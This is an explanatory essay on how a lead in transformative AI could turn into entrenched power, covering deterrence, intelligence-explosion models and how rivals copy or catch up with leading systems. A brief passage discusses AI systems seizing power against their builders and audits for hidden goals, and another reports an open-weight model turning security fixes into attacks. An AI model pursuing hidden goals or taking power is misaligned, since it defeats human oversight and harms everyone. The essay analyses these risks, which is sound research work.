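# Concentration of power from transformative AI: first-mover advantage, chokepoints and the loss of deterrence

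## What AI-driven concentration of power means

AI-driven concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence lets one country, one company or a small group of people gain control over everyone else and keep it. Outcomes range from mild to severe. At the mild end, a few technology firms become very rich and influential, as oil and railway firms did before them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, sets three conditions for the severe end: AI must help a person or group acquire power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This excludes a rich company that voters can still regulate, because its power is not entrenched, and a dictator who gained power without AI.

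Power today is unequal but fairly spread out. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Nuclear weapons also restrain the strongest states, since several of their rivals could retaliate against an attack by destroying their cities. Some writers on AI think that a large enough lead in AI could make one actor far richer than its rivals and no longer deterred by their nuclear weapons.

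### The main terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends on effects rather than ability, so many merely competent systems would meet it if they ran most of a country's offices and factories. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that beat every living physicist, programmer and military planner at their own work. A superintelligence could run in one data centre for months before the wider economy changed much. The *leader* is the country, bloc or company with the most capable AI, and the *follower* is the rival behind it.

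A *first-mover advantage* is a time-limited benefit from getting a capability before rivals do. The usual example is the early atomic age, which the blogger pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war while the advantage lasted. President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill, and the advantage ended once the Soviets had bombers and then long-range missiles.

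The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for something much larger. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Nobody has ever had one, so the proposed examples are smaller in scale. Readers who discussed the summary suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers objected that epidemics and local allies explained much of their success. Readers also disagreed about the American atomic monopoly, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and a handful of early bombs might not have defeated it.

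An actor may be able to dominate others without being willing to do so. Bostrom kept ability and willingness separate, but pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as having both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A plague engineered to spare a chosen few might then count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never release it. Eisenhower's refusal shows why the narrower definition is useful, although an election can change whether a country is willing to use a weapon it already has.

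Concentration of power could lead to a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such matters as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually and saw benefits in it, chiefly an end to arms races. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

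A *chokepoint* is an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute, so whoever controls it can deny it to others. Advanced chips are the standard example. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

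### How deterrence works

Deterring an attack means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it would gain by attacking. A country that fears invasion can put enough troops on the border to make the invasion fail, which is called deterrence by denial, or threaten to bomb the invader's cities, which is called deterrence by punishment. According to Michael Mazarr's chapter in *NL ARMS 2020* (2021), most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, because an aggressor can see the troops but may doubt that the victim would carry out a punishment that invites further escalation. Deterrence therefore depends on what the attacker believes. In 1941, Japan's leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States. The Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any point in the Cold War but didn't, because of what might follow.

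Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, and a threat to punish is worth little if the attacker can destroy the weapons behind it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) considered a country with ten bombers facing an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He put the chance of any one bomber surviving at about one in a million, even if the bombers were heavily sheltered and dispersed to ten sites. A country therefore needs a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack. Lawrence Freedman explains in the same volume that missile submarines eventually provided this because they are very hard to find. When both sides have such forces, neither can win by shooting first, a situation strategists call *mutual assured destruction*. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, said in 1967 that 400 American warheads would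 destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, McNamara's term was "assured destruction", and a critic, Donald Brennan, added "mutual", which produced the acronym MAD.

### History of the idea

The claim about AI and dominance took shape over about sixty years. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces one root to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip humans quickly and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first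 such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument is about machines and humans in general, and leaves open what happens between the people who own the first machine and the people who own the second.

In a 2005 essay, Bostrom wrote that someone with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up, and that better surveillance might then make the resulting order permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how far ahead a project would have to be. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead could be enough if progress accelerated steeply, because a project that started just behind might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

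The AI researcher Paul Christiano responded in a guest note to the same summary that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. The required jump shrinks as budgets grow. A 10,000-fold gain on $1 billion comes to $10 trillion, which a project spending $100 billion would reach with a hundredfold gain.

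The boldest version is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that, given a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and that the advantage would hold even against an opponent's nuclear weapons. The main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Aschenbrenner credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. The war is strong evidence that a technological lead can rout a large conventional army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that a lead can defeat a nuclear deterrent.

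The expected speed has also changed since Bostrom's book. In the early 2010s, many people who worried about superintelligence pictured a program that rewrote its own code and went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks. Large language models need long training runs, so pimpale infers that the same progress would take months to years. Several projects could then be advancing at once, which makes a decisive advantage for any one of them less likely. The idea that one project could gain such an advantage still has a following. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found it common enough among experts to name it the "dominance doctrine".

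### The argument as a chain

Taken apart, the case for lasting dominance by a small group rests on six claims, each of which assumes the ones above it.

1. The leader's gap widens. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so a small head start grows.
2. Followers cannot copy the leader's system by theft, by hiring its staff or by training on its outputs, or they manage it too late.
3. Followers cannot get the inputs, above all chips, to build an equal system themselves.
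4. The gap turns into wealth and force. The leader's economy outgrows the others (RAND researchers call an irreversible version of this a decisive economic advantage), and its laboratories and factories turn out better weapons in larger numbers.
5. Followers cannot deter the leader, either by threatening retaliation or by threatening to sabotage its AI projects in advance, a proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.
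6. Nobody inside the leading country or company can check the people in charge.

An argument that depends on a long series of claims is less likely to be true than it feels. For illustration, if each of the six claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. If one of them has only a 20% chance, the combined chance falls below 7%.

A lead in AI may not result in full concentration of power, and the outcome depends on what prevents it. If followers can copy the leader's system within months and have the chips to run it, the leader has little more than a first-mover advantage. If nuclear deterrence holds, the leader may grow enormously rich but still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. If courts, legislatures and soldiers can still constrain the country's leadership, that country might dominate the world without being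 controlled by a small clique.

Multiplying the odds of the individual claims understates the overall probability, for two reasons. First, some claims can substitute for others. A leader whose own progress slowed, for example, could still pull away by cutting followers off from chips. Second, a very fast intelligence explosion would make most of the claims more likely together, because rivals would have less time to copy, build or arm, and officials would have less time to notice. Anyone confident of such an explosion will put the odds of each claim well above 80%.

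The leader needs every claim in its own chain to hold, but the follower's deterrent also depends on a chain of conditions. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker who could reliably stop the whole force at any one of these hurdles would not need to stop it at the others.

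### Dominance over what, and by whom

Dominance can mean control of a market, a country or the world, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Nvidia's 83% market share gives it high profits and some political influence, but its customers can design their own chips and governments can regulate it. Worries about AI-enabled coups concern control of a country, meaning its government and armed forces. Control of the world is what Bostrom calls a singleton. 80,000 Hours takes the danger very seriously, but still thinks the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future could be long, because not even the most powerful government makes all of them now.

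Powerful AI could also arrive without a dominant owner. Grace points out that the copies of a system might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because they would work for thousands of different customers. Most technologies have ended up spread among many users in this way. Whether the leader gains a decisive advantage therefore depends as much on how widely it sells or shares its best systems as on how good they are.

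A separate body of work concerns AI systems that take power themselves, against the wishes of everyone who built them, rather than people who use AI to take power. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "extinction doctrine" and find that its supporters largely agree with believers in dominance about how fast and how far AI will develop. The two groups disagree about control. The dominance argument holds only if the winner's superintelligence keeps obeying the winner, because otherwise the winner gains nothing by coming first in the race.

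The same safeguard can address both dangers. An audit for hidden goals in an AI system could catch goals that an executive planted as well as goals that arose by accident in training. But reducing one danger can increase the other. 80,000 Hours notes that would-be usurpers would be less willing to rely on an AI to seize power if they suspected it might turn on them. Progress in making AI obedient therefore removes one reason for them to hold back.

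## How a lead of months could become a large gap in capability

People usually measure a lead in AI in months, but the capability gap it produces depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times the follower's capability. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

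Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same system would. An eightfold lead is therefore like having eight times as many equally good researchers, not a system eight times as clever, and it may be much less useful in a negotiation or a war than in a laboratory. They very roughly estimate that capability in the mid-2020s improves 64-fold a year, counting both better software and more computing power. That is a doubling every two months, so a three-month lead at that pace would be a gap of about 2.8 times.

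Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another over the previous couple of years, close enough that customers can more or less swap one company's chatbot for another's. Cotra worries that a lead of the same length would matter far more once AI enormously speeds up AI research, because whichever company was ahead at that point could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

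The gap need not last, though. If a follower makes the same progress as the leader but L months later, the gap between them equals whatever the leader has gained in the last L months, so it is widest when the leader's progress is fastest. If progress then levels off because the remaining improvements are too hard to find, the follower reaches the same level L months later and the gap closes. A three-month lead therefore gives the leader roughly three months of great superiority, unless it uses that time to make a lasting change. The delay can also change, since a follower with fewer chips falls further behind and one that can copy the leader's work catches up sooner.

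### Whether gradual progress is enough

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress stayed gradual and many companies shared in it. Kokotajlo reasoned that at any time since the industrial revolution, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world, given that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. No power ever got that far ahead, because ideas leak out of a whole economy over decades. But if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to 30 years, and technology companies already have leads of that size. A leader that kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones would also find new ideas faster, and so pull further ahead.

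Kokotajlo later decided that the last step was wrong. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind pushing both cars equally, the distance hardly grows and the lead in time shrinks sharply. For example, 300 secret ideas give a three-year lead when the field finds 100 ideas a year, but a lead of less than four months when it finds 1,000.

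Both versions are still useful because they answer different questions. A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, the two-car case favours the leader, because its lead in time stays fixed while the lead it needs keeps shrinking. In the windy case, the leader's lead in time shrinks about as fast as the lead it needs, which favours the follower. The outcome depends mainly on how much of all progress the leader makes on its own and keeps secret. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough.

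### The feedback from automated research

The stronger argument for a widening gap is Good's intelligence explosion, which Eth and Davidson model. They suppose that AI systems take over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

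The parameter r measures which of these forces is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work ever done on the problem) doubles. At r = 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double the software once, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. If available research effort grows in proportion to software, it also doubles each time. Each software doubling then takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last, and progress speeds up. At r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work as the last and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

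Small differences in r compound. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold improvement) take a little over six months at r = 1.2 and just over two years at r = 0.8. The table uses the same formula to show the leader's advantage over a follower who automates research three months later and then improves in exactly the same way.

| Months since the leader automated its research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
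|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 times | 8 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 55 times |
| 12 | 2.1 times | 8 times | Leader at its limits, follower nearly there |

In the last column, the formula reaches infinity after about nine months, which only means that some physical limit would stop progress before then. The first row shows that r makes surprisingly little difference over the first three months. The speed of the first doubling matters more. If it took two months instead of one, the middle figure in that row would drop from 8 to 2.8. Eth and Davidson chose one month largely for illustration.

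Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In their example with r = 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. That is roughly the pace of the mid-2020s, but it starts from systems that can already do all of AI research.

### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The most relevant estimate Eth and Davidson found is for image recognition. The research group Epoch AI measured effort in that field by counting publishing authors, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.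 Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because they leave out gains from using a finished model better and gains in what models can do at all. Their best guess for current AI is 1 to 4.

Limited computing power for experiments is the main reason to discount that guess. During the period these estimates cover, researchers had more chips every year, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Growing computing power also let them search for good algorithms at scales nobody had explored. A leader with a fixed stock of chips and a million automated researchers might not have enough computing power to keep most of them busy.

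Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. They add that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and shift work towards methods that need little computing power. Eth and Davidson still cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both runaway progress and progress that fizzles out. They give a 30% to 60% chance of an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

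Training time also limits how fast the leader can improve. If every new generation of AI needs a training run of several months, faster research cannot produce a better system until the next run finishes. Runs can get shorter, but only if the developer uses some of its efficiency gains to train faster rather than to train larger systems. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, any number fits into 8 months. Davidson estimates that retraining would multiply the time from automated research to strongly superhuman AI by between one and three. Such a delay makes the maximum gap smaller, because the leader completes fewer doublings before the follower arrives.

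*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because earlier work relied on flawed data and flawed models. This criticism is fair. The number of people publishing on a subject is a crude measure of research effort, and because researchers and chips multiplied over the same years, the historical record can't easily separate their effects. The published estimates can't distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 0.8, even though the two values imply very different futures.

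### Measurements from 2026

By late 2026 there was more direct evidence, because AI was already doing part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) took this as a sign that AI development could speed up. That may be right, but the 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate. It doesn't measure the share of all research that AI does or how fast research moves.

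The rate also varied, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Uneven automation limits the speed-up. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Eth and Davidson point out that people can move to the remaining work. Once AI does 95% of the tasks, the same staff can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%. This helps when adding people speeds up a task, but much less when everyone has to wait for one training run or one executive's decision.

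*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of work by its human researchers. Much of that output may be work that no company would have paid a person to do, such as a fifth variant of an experiment or a routine check, so the pace of discovery may have risen much less than the output.

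In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. After pretraining each model and before training it further, OpenAI had tested how well it predicted a fixed set of the company's own code that it had not seen. The score, log-perplexity, is lower when the model predicts the text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

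Automated research could produce such a bend, but the commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI fixed a problem that had stopped the company from scaling up this stage of training for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI drew on a backlog of human research and then made a few quick increases in scale. gw does not claim that this is what happened, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the line should flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas automated research would keep it steep.

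Falling loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend when loss did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, so a model that is much better at predicting the next word may not be equally better at long pieces of work. The indices are a better guide to the size of a leader's advantage because that advantage depends on long pieces of work.

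### Forecasts

An estimate from METR changed some minds. It judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion by their group, the AI Futures Project.

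They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

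That is a large revision to rest mainly on one uncertain estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The cause is also in doubt. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, the blogger nostalgebraist points to a similar jump in 2024, when OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which large-scale reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the jump. Anthropic's models also show one doubling of pace, but in late 2025. Since the industry as a whole did not speed up twice, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

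Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. It dates an acceleration to the months when developers adopted reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. One of its four measures, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training had not focused on such conditions. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace is a one-off gain from a new method, and a forecast that treats it as the start of a feedback loop will predict dates that are too early.

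If an intelligence explosion comes in 2027, the leader will almost certainly be one of today's front-runners, with a lead of months. Today's ranking is a poor guide to who will be ahead if it comes in the late 2030s.

### What a leader could do in the window

Even a very large gap is useful only if the leader can act on it before the follower catches up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would enable complete domination. One reason for doubt is timing. Software doublings can happen within weeks on existing chips, but turning better software into wealth and weapons takes longer because it requires factories, materials and tests.

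In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect research to speed up least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics, and most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science. A leader with a three-month lead could therefore expect to find thousands of flaws in its rivals' software, or to design a new weapon, but it might not have time to build the weapon in quantity.

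Everyone who has to respond would also be at a disadvantage, because people can't speed up their thinking to match the pace of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Many institutions also have fixed schedules. A government might need most of a three-month window just to establish that it had fallen behind, particularly if the leader kept its best systems for internal use.

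The leader also has to choose when to stop improving its AI and start using it, because chips that run AI weapons designers or hackers cannot also run AI researchers. In the table's fastest case, a leader that switched all its chips from research to use at month three would be 11 times ahead, while one that waited until month six would be 55 times ahead. But a follower that keeps improving its AI will reach the leader's level three months after the leader switches.

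## How quickly rivals catch up with or copy a leading AI system

Rivals get parts of a leading AI developer's work through published research, staff who change employer, distillation, theft of the trained model and open-weight releases. They also discover some of the same things on their own. A rival that had to work everything out for itself would stay behind by the leader's full head start, so how much of the lead remains depends on which of these channels are open. Some transfer only ideas, while others transfer the whole system.

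### Published research and departing staff

When a paper describes a new training method, followers can skip the failed attempts that led to it. They still need chips, data and engineers to use the method, and companies often leave out the details that make it work at large scale. A leader can choose not to publish, but rivals can still see from its products what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method to itself. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek published its method, so other followers no longer had to guess how to train such a model.

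SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes a recurring cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer and reproduce its advance. On a scale where the best result of the period is set to 100, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024. The next gap closed faster, with DeepSeek V3 coming within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o was released.

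Employees who move to a rival bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run from breaking down. They can't legally take the model or its code, and their knowledge goes out of date faster when the leader is improving faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still flows between the leading laboratories and between countries, and count this as a sign that no all-out race has begun. A government could stop much of this movement with security clearances and travel limits, as in nuclear weapons work. A company has weaker tools, since California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses. A company can split its secrets among small teams, but that also slows its own research.

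### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a stronger model's ability without learning how its developer produced it. The follower collects many of the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, which leaves less to find out by trial and error. The follower still needs a good model to start from. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong pretrained models of their own. It argues that distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between such a model and the frontier. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in this debate, but its account fits the fact that weak developers don't reach the frontier by distilling.

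Followers get surprisingly far on small budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, nevertheless made the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in hacking tests in 2026. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, two points below GPT-5. By Epoch AI's figures, it took about an eleventh of the training computation of GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better training methods and distillation probably each account for some of that saving, but the totals don't show how much.

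To prevent distillation, a leader has to control who uses its models and what they see. It can refuse service to suspected copiers, look for accounts with unusual patterns of use and hide most of a model's reasoning. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to stop state-backed distillation. Delaying release sets a firmer limit, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. If a leader releases each model six months after finishing it, anyone who relies on distillation starts at least six months behind.

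### Theft and open-weight releases

A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, gets the leader's whole system at once. The rival still needs enough chips to run many copies, and people who can use and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI systems may increasingly supply that expertise. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise a company to level 4 or 5.

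A stolen model becomes outdated quickly when the leader is improving quickly. But the thief can use even a three-month-old copy for AI research. If the thief had as many chips as the leader, one late theft could cut even a lead of several years to three months. AI could help companies find and fix security holes, but it could also help intruders, and it is unclear which side will gain more.

An open-weight release gives followers a model's weights legally and for free. They usually don't get the training data, and they can't get a better model than the best one released. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so open releases mostly help developers and users who are further behind than China. Only the developers that release weights can stop this, and they can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

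As open-weight models improve, the minimum capability available to everyone rises. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In October 2026 it reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A leader's rivals would have at least this much capability even if they had no other way to catch up.

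### Independent rediscovery

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent, a close relative of its determinant, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts had seen this as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) puts the interval between the releases at about four hours and attributes the first proof to an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude.

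OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic's paper in those four hours. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) finds the techniques similar but notes that the two papers prove different bounds. OpenAI's later paper proves a slightly weaker bound, and someone working from Anthropic's paper would have had no reason to settle for a weaker one.

Still, the shared date is weak evidence of when each company found its proof. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so either one may have held its proof for weeks. The problem was also an obvious target for both companies. But if both could solve a 47-year-old problem by the same day, they can't have been very far apart in mathematics.

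Such coincidences will become more common as researchers adopt the same tools. Scientific American describes two teams that submitted proofs of the same result on the same day and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A member of each team had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rival found a result independently or learned of it through a leak. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a step towards a solution, made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress during the previous week and adopted their method. OpenAI denied having seen the work, according to Live Science. If Buckmaster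 is right, learning which approach was working gave a well-equipped rival most of what it needed.

A follower that rediscovers an advance understands it fully and can build on it, but needs researchers and computing power close to the leader's. Secrecy slows such a follower only by hiding which approaches work. A leader that wants to prevent rediscovery has to deny its rivals these inputs, for example through export controls on chips.

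### Time behind and distance behind

People who say that a follower is "four months behind" usually mean that the leader reached the follower's present level four months ago. This lag can give a very different impression from the gap between their current abilities. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on an index of difficult tests run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

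Epoch AI's own index also shows a smaller gap in months than in points. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was behind by four months on average, and by 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two measures differ partly because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless an older closed model is clearly better, allowing for statistical error. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

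A lag of a few months can also hide a large gap in ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. But in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

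scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. The lags above all look backward, at levels that followers have already reached. A leader deciding how long it can exploit an advantage needs the forward-looking gap, meaning the time until the follower reaches the leader's level of today. The two are equal if both sides improve along the same path. If the leader has found something that the follower cannot reproduce, the forward-looking gap is longer, and nobody knows its length until the follower arrives.

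### The newest figures

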